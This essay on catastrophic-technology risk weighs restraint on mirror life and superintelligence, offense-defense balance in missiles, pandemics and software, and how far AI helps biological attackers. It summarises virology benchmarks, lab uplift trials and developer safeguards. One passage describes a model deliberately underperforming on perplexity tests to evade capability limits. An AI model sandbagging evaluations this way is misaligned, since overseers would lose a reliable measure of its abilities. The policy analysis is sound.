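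Before the Manhattan Project, Szilard persuaded some physicists not to publish their work on nuclear fission. Others refused because they wanted to publish in an active field where a paper could make a reputation, or because they regarded openness as sacred. US agencies later tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption developed in the 1970s and 1980s. Encryption was useful to many people, and anyone who had the method could copy it.

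In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein (2026) estimates that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away. No company sells it and no army relies on it. Some scientists gave up a long-term ambition to create it, but they could still work on mirror molecules or ordinary synthetic cells. Giving it up would have been harder if they had been a year from success.

Creating mirror life would also be very expensive. CRS (2025), the research service of the US Congress, cites an estimate that doing so within a decade would take an effort equivalent to the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. The $4 million American grant was about a thousandth of that. If the large funders refuse to pay, most scientists will find it very hard to continue.

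The number of capable laboratories matters because any one of them could end the restraint. If each has an independent one-in-1,000 chance per year of building a mirror bacterium, the chance that at least one succeeds within 30 years is about 14 percent with five laboratories and about 78 percent with 50. A norm that works today could therefore fail as the technology gets cheaper and more laboratories can use it, even if no laboratory becomes less responsible.

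A mirror bacterium would also be a poor weapon for anyone who wanted to survive using it, since it might kill people on every side. Bostrom gives a similar example from the Second World War. According to Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, Werner Heisenberg discussed the possibility of a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and this may have reduced Hitler's enthusiasm for an atomic bomb. But fear of uncontrollable harm does not restrain people who want everyone to die. Kalra and colleagues add that some governments or scientists might reject the evidence of danger or believe they could control the organism.

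This last feature makes mutual restraint easier. If one country suspects another of building mirror life, building its own would give it no protection. Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States commit to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that others are. They also favor openness, because secret research could make rivals suspicious and because the materials and skills exist in many countries. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, from The Roots of Progress, similarly says the threat is avoidable only if people have common knowledge of it.

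Restraint has held so far, but nobody has yet been able to build a mirror bacterium. Two scientists writing in Think Global Health doubt that anyone could stop a sufficiently motivated attacker once the technology was feasible. Kalra and colleagues also expect few reliable early warnings. The mirror-life case is good evidence that scientists will abandon a distant project with small benefits, but little evidence that a ban could survive for a century after the project became easy.

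### Proposals to ban or limit superintelligent AI

Some politicians and AI developers want similar restraint for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026).

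Like the mirror-life recommendations, the bill forbids both the final product and some of the steps toward it. But almost nobody needs a complete mirror genome for another purpose, while the precursors of superintelligence may be abilities that people already use and pay for, which is why Reason warns about today's AI in its headline. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is closer to the narrow red lines that Escher recommends for mirror life, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much help from AI a human researcher could accept.

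On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability ("OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", The Next Web, November 2026). A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each successive word in a passage a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each word a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

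Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, replied on December 4 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier", Anthropic (December 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A developer might train a model to predict the test passages badly without making it less capable. Kaplan also warned that the limit would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results and can make it much better at a task without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

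AI becomes more capable by degrees, and each new model may be only a little better than the last. Even developers who want a limit therefore have to agree on where the dangerous range begins and how to tell when a model has reached it. Limiting mirror life does not require such a measure, because a mirror organism either can reproduce or cannot.

AI does share one helpful feature with mirror life. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, because training them requires enormous computing hardware resources. An agreement among those companies could cover much of the most advanced work, if someone could verify compliance. But a trained model is much easier to copy than to create, and anybody can download and run an open-weight model.

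AI lacks most of the other favorable conditions. It is already a large business, and each improvement can bring in more customers, so a company that stops gives up far more than the mirror-life scientists did. Many developers also think superintelligence is much closer than biologists think mirror life is. A government might hope to gain military or economic power from better AI, so it might break an agreement if it feared that a rival was about to do so. A country that feared a rival was about to build mirror life would have no good reason to build its own.

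Giving up superintelligence might also mean giving up protection against other dangers, which was one of the reasons Bostrom gave in 2002 for developing it. Altman and Brockman's proposal would keep that protection possible by delaying each advance until safeguards are ready. This is closer to differential technological development than to a permanent ban, but if adequate safeguards are impossible, the delay would have to be permanent. Altman and Brockman say they would accept that, since they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

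## Whether protection can catch up with destruction

Differential technological development can deal with a dangerous weapon only if protection eventually catches up with it. Bostrom thinks protection may never catch up with nuclear weapons. The results of decades of work on defenses against missiles, epidemics and software attacks suggest that the chances of catching up differ greatly from one threat to another.

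### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

If an attacker and a defender both double their spending, the balance between them often shifts, even though the ratio of their spending stays the same. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this with models of ground invasions and software attacks. In these models, growth on both sides helps the attacker while spending is low and helps the defender once it is high enough.

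In the software model, a program has N flaws that nobody has found. The attacker and the defender search independently, each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the defender repairs every flaw they find. If the attacker's effort is A and the defender's is D, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is

E[S] = min(N, A) · (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. For a program with ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

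| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both put little effort into finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything they find. As both put in more effort, the defender will have already repaired most of the flaws the attacker finds, and eventually all of them.

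Walls work similarly. A wall along half a border is nearly useless if an army can walk around it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940.

Defense wins at high levels of spending only if the defender can cover every route of attack and the defenses on each route hold. These conditions help explain why missile defense has gone so much worse than software defense.

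### Nuclear weapons

The United States has tried to defend itself against ballistic missiles for more than 65 years, at a cost of about $400 billion in 2020 dollars. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), nobody has shown that any of the resulting systems works against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. The physicists expect American defenses to remain weak for the next 15 years even against a comparatively easy attack, in which North Korea launches a single missile or ten in quick succession. Systems such as Israel's Iron Dome have a much easier task because they defend against shorter-range, non-nuclear missiles.

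The only system that protects the continental United States from long-range missiles has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California. A North Korean missile would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston, and its warhead would coast through space for 20 to 30 of them. Each interceptor releases a small vehicle that has to pick out the warhead and crash into it. But the missile can also release balloons, and the warhead may be inside one of them. Light and heavy objects follow the same path in space because there is no air to slow the lighter ones. The operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they could not rule out, so they would run out after about ten objects.

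Since 1999 the interceptors have hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests, under favorable conditions. In every successful test, the testers chose a time when the sun would light up the target. Any decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and the interceptor's designers programmed it to use that difference to tell them apart. Nobody has tested the system against several missiles at once. The Pentagon's testing office is more positive than the physicists, and says the system, with all its planned sensors, can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures.

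Politics explains some of this record. A treaty limited missile defenses from 1972 to 2002, and the United States then hurried to meet a presidential deadline in 2004. It installed most of the interceptors before their designs had passed an intercept test. A better-run program might have produced more reliable interceptors, but it would still have had to tell warheads from decoys, and the physicists report little progress on that problem.

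Missile defense also seems to lack the kind of scaling that eventually helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model of missiles attacking a ship. The attacker launches A missiles and the defender spreads D interceptors evenly among them. If each interceptor has a chance P of stopping its missile, and each remaining missile has a chance Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

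E[S] = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A).

As a rough illustration, suppose P is 0.55, as in the American tests, Q is 1, and the defender fires four interceptors at each missile. On average, 0.4 out of 10 missiles get through, 4 out of 100, and 41 out of 1,000. If both sides double their forces, twice as many missiles get through.

The defender could fire more interceptors at each missile. With nine per missile, fewer than one missile in 1,000 would get through, but this would take 9,000 interceptors. At the present cost of about $70 million each, the total would be $630 billion. If every missile released ten convincing balloons, the defender would need 99,000 interceptors, at a cost of almost $7 trillion. Even this estimate favors the defense too much, because it assumes that interceptors fail independently, and a good decoy might fool all of them.

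Attackers can add weapons more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. Nielsen cites an estimate of $4.9 million, in 1996 dollars, for one large American thermonuclear bomb, not counting delivery. In theory, a defender could put enough interceptors in the sky to stop every weapon, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are less pessimistic about drones. Defensive drones could hover around a target, coordinate closely and attack several enemies in turn, so they might be able to cover every approach. They think larger swarms would probably help attackers first, and consider it plausible but far from certain that defenders would benefit later.

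Destroying a missile while its engines are still burning would avoid the decoys, but that phase lasts only three to five minutes. Interceptors in low orbit are always moving, so few of them are near the launch site at any moment. The American Physical Society calculates that stopping one of North Korea's newer solid-fuel missiles would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and that stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000.

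President Trump's Golden Dome program is supposed to include such interceptors. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system of this kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The space interceptors account for more than 60 percent of the cost but could engage only ten targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. Defense One (2026) reports that the total would fall to $448 billion without them. The space layer would therefore cost about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once. The budget office warned that a full-scale attack by a comparable power could overwhelm the whole system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years*.

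General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, rejects this estimate and says he will stay within $185 billion. The two figures are hard to compare because the budget office had to invent its own design. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the office received its first briefing from the program five days before a Senate hearing on September 29. At that hearing, Senator Angus King said protecting the whole country appeared to be "not in the cards".

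Golden Dome's first large tests focused on software and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Lockheed Martin says its new interceptor for the existing system has passed two important tests, though motor problems delayed it by 18 months (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, 2026). Neither set of tests solves the decoy problem.

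The American Physical Society argues that missile defense gives decisive protection "only once it is nearly perfect", because a single warhead could kill a million people. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is much higher, at about 1.2 billion deaths. A defense that stopped 96 percent of a thousand warheads might therefore save civilization even if it failed to protect dozens of cities, provided that smoke from the fires did not ruin harvests worldwide.

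Nobody is close to building such a defense, and rivals can respond to one long before it is finished. China may be building several hundred new missile silos. Russia and China could also use weapons that avoid missile defenses, such as nuclear-armed underwater drones, and a terrorist with an "easy nuke" would not need a missile.

Destruction has thus kept its advantage for eight decades. Civilization has survived without a good defense partly because the nine nuclear-armed states have had strong reasons not to use their weapons, and partly because hardly anyone else can make them. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, thought anyone who already had the nuclear material would find it alarmingly simple to build a crude bomb. The main protection against nuclear terrorism is therefore that the material is hard to produce.

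### Pandemics

Vaccines may come too late to stop a fast epidemic. The first Covid vaccine was authorized almost eleven months after the virus's genome was published. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to reduce this to 100 days. But if cases doubled every three days, one case would become more than eight billion after 33 doublings, or 99 days. A real epidemic would slow down earlier as it ran out of people to infect, but other measures would still have to hold it back until a vaccine was ready.

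A cure may also be harder to find than a poison or a pathogen. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone developed with a weaker model.

Carl Shulman, who writes about long-term risks, described in his 2020 essay *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* how a rich, technologically advanced society could protect itself against pathogens in general. It could use clean air, protective equipment and early detection, which don't require knowing in advance which pathogen is coming.

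Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future research, but their two conditions suggest why Shulman's approach could work. There are too many possible pathogens to prepare for each one, but they have only a few routes into the human body. An attacker might change a virus so that no existing antibody recognizes it, but if it spreads through the air, it still has to travel on particles, and a filter catches those whatever virus they carry. Laboratories test high-quality filters with particles of about the size that is hardest to catch, so the filters catch even more of the larger and smaller ones.

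A well-fitting N95 respirator blocks at least 95 percent of these particles. If two people wear one, and each respirator works equally well in both directions, at most 0.25 percent of the virus gets from one person to the other. If everybody wore a respirator all the time, this would easily stop Buterin's imaginary plague, in which each patient initially infects 18 others.

People have to take respirators off to eat, sleep and wash. If they wore them during 90 percent of the contact that spreads the disease, each case would still cause about 1.8 new ones. At 95 percent the number would be 0.9, and the epidemic would shrink. Better filters would make almost no difference, because nearly all remaining infections would happen while people had their respirators off.

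Clean indoor air can protect people during those hours. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, by Eadie and colleagues (2022), tested lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs but hardly penetrates human skin. Five lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by 98.4 percent, equivalent to the effect of 184 additional air changes an hour.

Evidence from ordinary buildings is weaker. In a trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, air filters in residents' rooms at Australian aged-care homes did not significantly reduce respiratory infections overall. People can also catch a disease in a dining room, or from someone beside them whose breath reaches them before a filter can clean it. Cleaning the air in one room may achieve little until the air in the other rooms is cleaned too.

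Stockpiled respirators help only if an outbreak is detected early enough to distribute them. Most wastewater monitoring looks for known pathogens, but sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could reveal an unknown one. If cases double every three days, a system that can detect an outbreak at one infection per 100,000 people will detect it about 20 days earlier than a system that needs one per 1,000. That is too little time to develop a vaccine, but it may be enough to distribute the respirators. If a disease spread for months without symptoms, detection might come too late, and people would have to rely on protection that is always running, such as air cleaning.

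Giving everyone a respirator seems affordable. If a reusable one cost $30 and lasted ten years, supplying the world's 8.3 billion people would cost about $250 billion, or $25 billion a year. The total is about a fifth of the budget office's estimate for Golden Dome, and the annual cost is about a fiftieth of what Bostrom's surveillance tags would cost at $140 per person. Cleaning the air would probably cost much more, because every building would need equipment, electricity and maintenance.

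Deployment is the weak point of protective technology. In 2023 ASHRAE, an American engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published one for controlling infectious particles in indoor air. Building owners do not have to follow it unless a law or local code requires it, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the owners.

Protecting people is also not always enough. Mirror life remains difficult to defend against because filters and respirators would do nothing for crops or forests. For diseases that spread between people through the air, though, the attackers' advantage looks temporary. Much of the technology needed for defense already exists, and attackers will keep their advantage until people install it.

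### Software

Software comes closest to meeting both of Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions. A program has a finite number of flaws, a repair usually holds, and copying the repair costs almost nothing. In 2019 they predicted that better automated tools might help attackers at first, but would clearly favor defenders if the tools became good enough to find most flaws faster than programmers created new ones. Different automated tools may also tend to find the same flaws, so an attacker would discover fewer that the defender had missed.

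AI developers can try to keep attackers behind defenders by restricting who may use their strongest models. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, according to "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (Anthropic, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

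AI can also prove that certain flaws are absent, so defenders do not have to find them one at a time. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it had found. This kind of work used to be extremely slow. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years ("LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale", Anthropic, October 2026).

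Each proof covers only a particular property under particular conditions. For example, one shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of mistake, and no proof about a program can stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger. But where a proof applies, the flaw it rules out does not exist, so even a smarter attacker cannot exploit it.

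A patch protects a system only after someone installs it. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once patches were available, organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit. The 2025 edition found that during the year organizations fully repaired only about 54 percent of the flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, such as the devices that let employees connect from home. Publishing a patch can also increase the danger for anyone who delays installing it, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

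*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) distinguishes "leading-edge" organizations, such as large technology companies that routinely invest in security, from "trailing-edge" ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example with ten flaws, if AI raises the attackers' effort from 2 to 10 while a trailing-edge organization's effort stays at 2, the number of usable flaws rises from 1.6 to 8. AI could therefore make the best-defended companies safer while making a small hospital much less safe.

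Repairing security flaws faster may now be worth more than finding them faster. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who can pay to speed up discovery, repair, or both, and an attacker who responds to that choice. In the model, enough investment stops the attacks, and it is worthwhile if either discovery or repair is cheap enough relative to the harm at stake. Otherwise the defender is better off accepting some attacks. AI is making discovery cheaper, but repair is still expensive for a hospital that cannot switch off its equipment for an update.

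### How long a head start lasts

Restricting a model gives defenders an advantage until attackers can get a similar model. A company can cut off customers who misuse a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Users can also often remove an open-weight model's safeguards with further training.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. The best open-weight models now come from China and are still some months behind. These estimates measure general ability, so the lag in the ability to find software flaws could be shorter or longer.

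A few months is not long compared with the time repairs take. Suppose defenders spend the first two months finding flaws and writing patches, and organizations then install half of the outstanding patches every 55 days. If attackers obtained a similar model after three months, about 68 percent of the patches would still be uninstalled. That share would be 15 percent if they obtained it after seven months and 2 percent after a year. The real shares would probably be higher, because some equipment never receives an update.

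If organizations installed patches twice as fast, only 2 percent of them would still be missing after seven months, the same as after a year at the slower speed. Governments that cannot delay open-weight models could therefore get much of the benefit of a delay by helping hospitals and small companies install updates faster.

Developers could also lengthen the head start by letting trusted defenders use a new model before its public release. The leading laboratories already have unreleased models that are stronger than their public ones, so this access could begin earlier than it does now. However, each organization with access is another place where someone could steal or misuse the model.

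A head start has a lasting effect only if defenders use it to find nearly all the flaws. In the ten-flaw example, raising the defenders' effort from 2 to 8 while the attackers stay at 2 reduces the number of usable flaws from 1.6 to 0.4. If the attackers then reach 8 as well, the number returns to 1.6, so the defenders' gain is only temporary. But if the defenders have reached 10 by then, the attackers find no flaws they can use.

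Software keeps changing, and each new AI model may find flaws that earlier ones missed. Defenders therefore need a new head start with each generation of models until few flaws remain. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* argues that when a field approaches the limit of possible performance, having a better model may give little advantage. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit more when both have equally good models. Defenders should benefit more in software, but attackers might benefit more in biology, where AI could also increase the number of people able to attack.

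### Temporary gaps and lasting advantages

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, because the goal either way is to shift the balance toward defense. This is sensible advice for an agency choosing security projects, but the answer matters for Bostrom's argument because a temporary advantage for attackers might require emergency measures for only a few years.

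Software vulnerabilities look temporary for organizations that can keep up, and potentially very long-lasting for those that cannot. Vulnerability to airborne pandemics also looks temporary, but when it ends depends as much on political decisions as on research. In both fields, people have yet to install many useful defenses that already exist. Differential technological development will disappoint if funders use it only to choose research projects, because delays in installing defenses prolong the vulnerability.

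Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that destruction can keep its advantage over protection for a very long time. Future technology could change this, but 65 years of work on missile defense give little reason to expect it soon. Even so, a lasting advantage for attackers does not by itself create a Type-1 vulnerability, and nuclear weapons are so hard to obtain that they have not created one.

The worst case for differential technological development is a weapon that is easy to make and impossible to defend against. As far as anyone knows, nuclear weapons are impossible to defend against but hard to make, while many software attacks are easy to make but can be defended against. Mirror bacteria might meet both conditions if the technology became cheap. A biological weapon aimed at people could meet both as long as governments don't install the available defenses.

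## How AI changes the number of people able to cause mass death

The difficulty of making nuclear weapons has protected the world better than any missile defense. Biological weapons may become easier to make, because AI can explain specialist methods to people without training in them. The danger depends on how many people become able to kill on a huge scale and what share of them would do it.

### Multiplying the able by the willing

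If N people are able to cause mass death and a share p of them would do so, the expected number of attackers is Np. For example, if one capable person in a million would act, the expected number of attackers among 10,000 capable specialists is 0.01. If AI raised the number of capable people to 10 million, the expected number of attackers would be 10. The chance of at least one attacker, about 1 − e^(−Np), would rise from 1 percent to more than 99.99 percent.

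Making specialists more capable raises the expected number of successful attacks much less than giving many more people the same ability. Suppose a specialist's attack has a 10 percent chance of success and AI doubles that chance. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.001 to 0.002. If AI instead gave 10 million people the specialists' original 10 percent chance, the expected number would be 1. Bostrom similarly argues that if only one in a million actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to, it would not be very alarming for a handful to have that ability.

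However, wider access only multiplies existing dangers. If the worst available weapon kills a few thousand people, ten attackers would do terrible harm but come nowhere near devastating civilization. Helping one expert team design a pathogen that kills billions could then be worse than helping ten million people make the weaker weapon.

Ability is also a matter of degree. Ten million people who would each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if they tried pose the same expected threat as 10,000 people who would be certain to succeed.

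The formula treats willingness and ability as independent, which they probably aren't. Becoming a virologist takes years of work alongside colleagues and supervisors, and many people who want to commit mass murder would drop out or attract attention. AI could help someone who wants to kill but hasn't had that training. People who gain the ability through AI might therefore include a larger share of willing attackers than specialists do.

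### What AI knows about virology

AI models now answer some specialist questions better than specialists. The Virology Capabilities Test covers solving problems that arise in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1 percent. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on such questions.

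Novices can use some of this knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with AI to novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a little over a threefold increase. The study's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is higher because it is a ratio of odds. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without it.

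Earlier studies found much smaller effects. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 made answers about creating biological threats only slightly more accurate, if at all. In a RAND exercise, attack plans were about equally viable whether or not the planners had AI. Newer models may explain the difference, but the studies also used different tasks.

None of these tests required anyone to make anything, and a person who learns why an experiment failed may still be unable to carry it out.

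### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do the physical work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resembled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless.

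The participants received safety training and a short course on using AI, but nobody taught them the laboratory methods. The AI group could use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

AI made no clear difference to the main result. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. This difference could have been chance, although it was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the procedures. Of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, 21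 were completed by more people with AI than without it.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that about 19 percent would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

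Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An improvement of that size could greatly increase the chance of completing a long project. For example, a novice with a 50 percent chance of completing each of ten steps has about a one in 1,000 chance of completing them all. If AI raised the chance at each step to 70 percent, the overall chance would be almost 3 percent, about 29 times as high. This assumes that AI helps equally at every step and that the person gets only one try at each, whereas people in the trial could try as often as they liked.

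*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which researchers asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless substance. The pilot had at most ten participants, so it was mainly useful for showing how to run such experiments.

### Why the novices failed

One explanation for the poor results in the larger trial is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task or watching others do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Videos can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean, which are hard to explain in text.

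Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. They read the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA assembly task. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt.

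The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21 percent. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who recognized the bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work.

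Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis that called the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated and found that current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with the newest models. Only another laboratory trial could measure that directly.

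The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they could complete the tasks separately. They did not have to buy anything suspicious, hide what they were doing, or turn a small sample into a weapon.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found a fivefold improvement from AI. The smaller increase in risk makes sense if many would-be attackers would still lack materials or a place to work.

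### People who already have some training

Novices are the largest group AI could help, but probably not the first to become dangerous. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with university-level training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Experts in neighboring fields could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. An organized group could divide the work among several people, and an insider at a laboratory could get around the checks that stop outsiders. The 2025 trial provides little evidence about any of these people.

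Anthropic (2026) reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 it had disrupted several kinds of misuse of its Claude models, including biological misuse. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), the company had blocked scientists whose work "could support biological weapons development". The scientists may not have wanted a weapon, since much of the same research can serve medicine, but the case suggests that a developer needs to watch its trained users as well as its novices.

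Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower one, CB-1, is mostly about how many people are able to attack. A model reaches it if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 is mostly about how much harm an attack could do, and a model reaches it if it could do the work of the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new weapon.

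In the system card (safety report) published with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

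Reaching CB-1 is not enough to make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, because many known weapons could not devastate civilization. Anthrax, for example, does not normally spread from person to person, so an attack mainly harms the people exposed to the original release. But a known pathogen that caused a severe pandemic could do damage on the scale Bostrom describes.

Company judgments like these depend on indirect tests, since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to work with other organizations on new tests for the CB-2 threshold, run more trials with human participants, and commission independent risk assessments. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May 2026.

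OpenAI is also testing for abilities that would matter to experts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one test in which a model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics, and another that measures whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. An outside company used harmless organisms to test how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. A model that scored high on any of these tests would be useful to medical researchers, which makes it hard to remove the dangerous ability without losing the benefit.

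### Safeguards and access

The number of people a model makes dangerous depends on who can use it without safeguards. With its 5.1 models, and later with 5.2, Anthropic gave vetted users Mythos and the public Fable, which has filters. The filters also hinder honest users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the earlier Fable 5 handed the conversation to a weaker model in response to a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions.

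If 10 million people could make a weapon with an unfiltered model and filters stop 99.9 percent of them, 10,000 capable people remain, the same number as in the original example with specialists. But the filters don't protect against a similar model that people can download and modify, and open-weight models are only months behind the best ones.

Specialized biological tools are often easy to obtain too. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 such tools in 76 countries. Researchers examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and 61.5 percent of those they classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Until recently, many of these tools were useful mainly to people who could program. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can increasingly run the design work themselves, so more people can use the tools.

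Restricting models to a few developers may also become harder. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $100,000 in five years. Kembery adds that if AI becomes able to make AI more efficient, the most expensive models could speed up the arrival of cheap, dangerous ones, but acknowledges that this kind of progress could also slow down.

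### What automated laboratories would change

If practical skill is the main barrier, robots could remove it. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble pieces of DNA correctly. Another system, which combined AI with a two-armed robot, grew cells about as well as people do by hand. These were limited demonstrations in well-equipped laboratories, and neither robot had to obtain its own materials.

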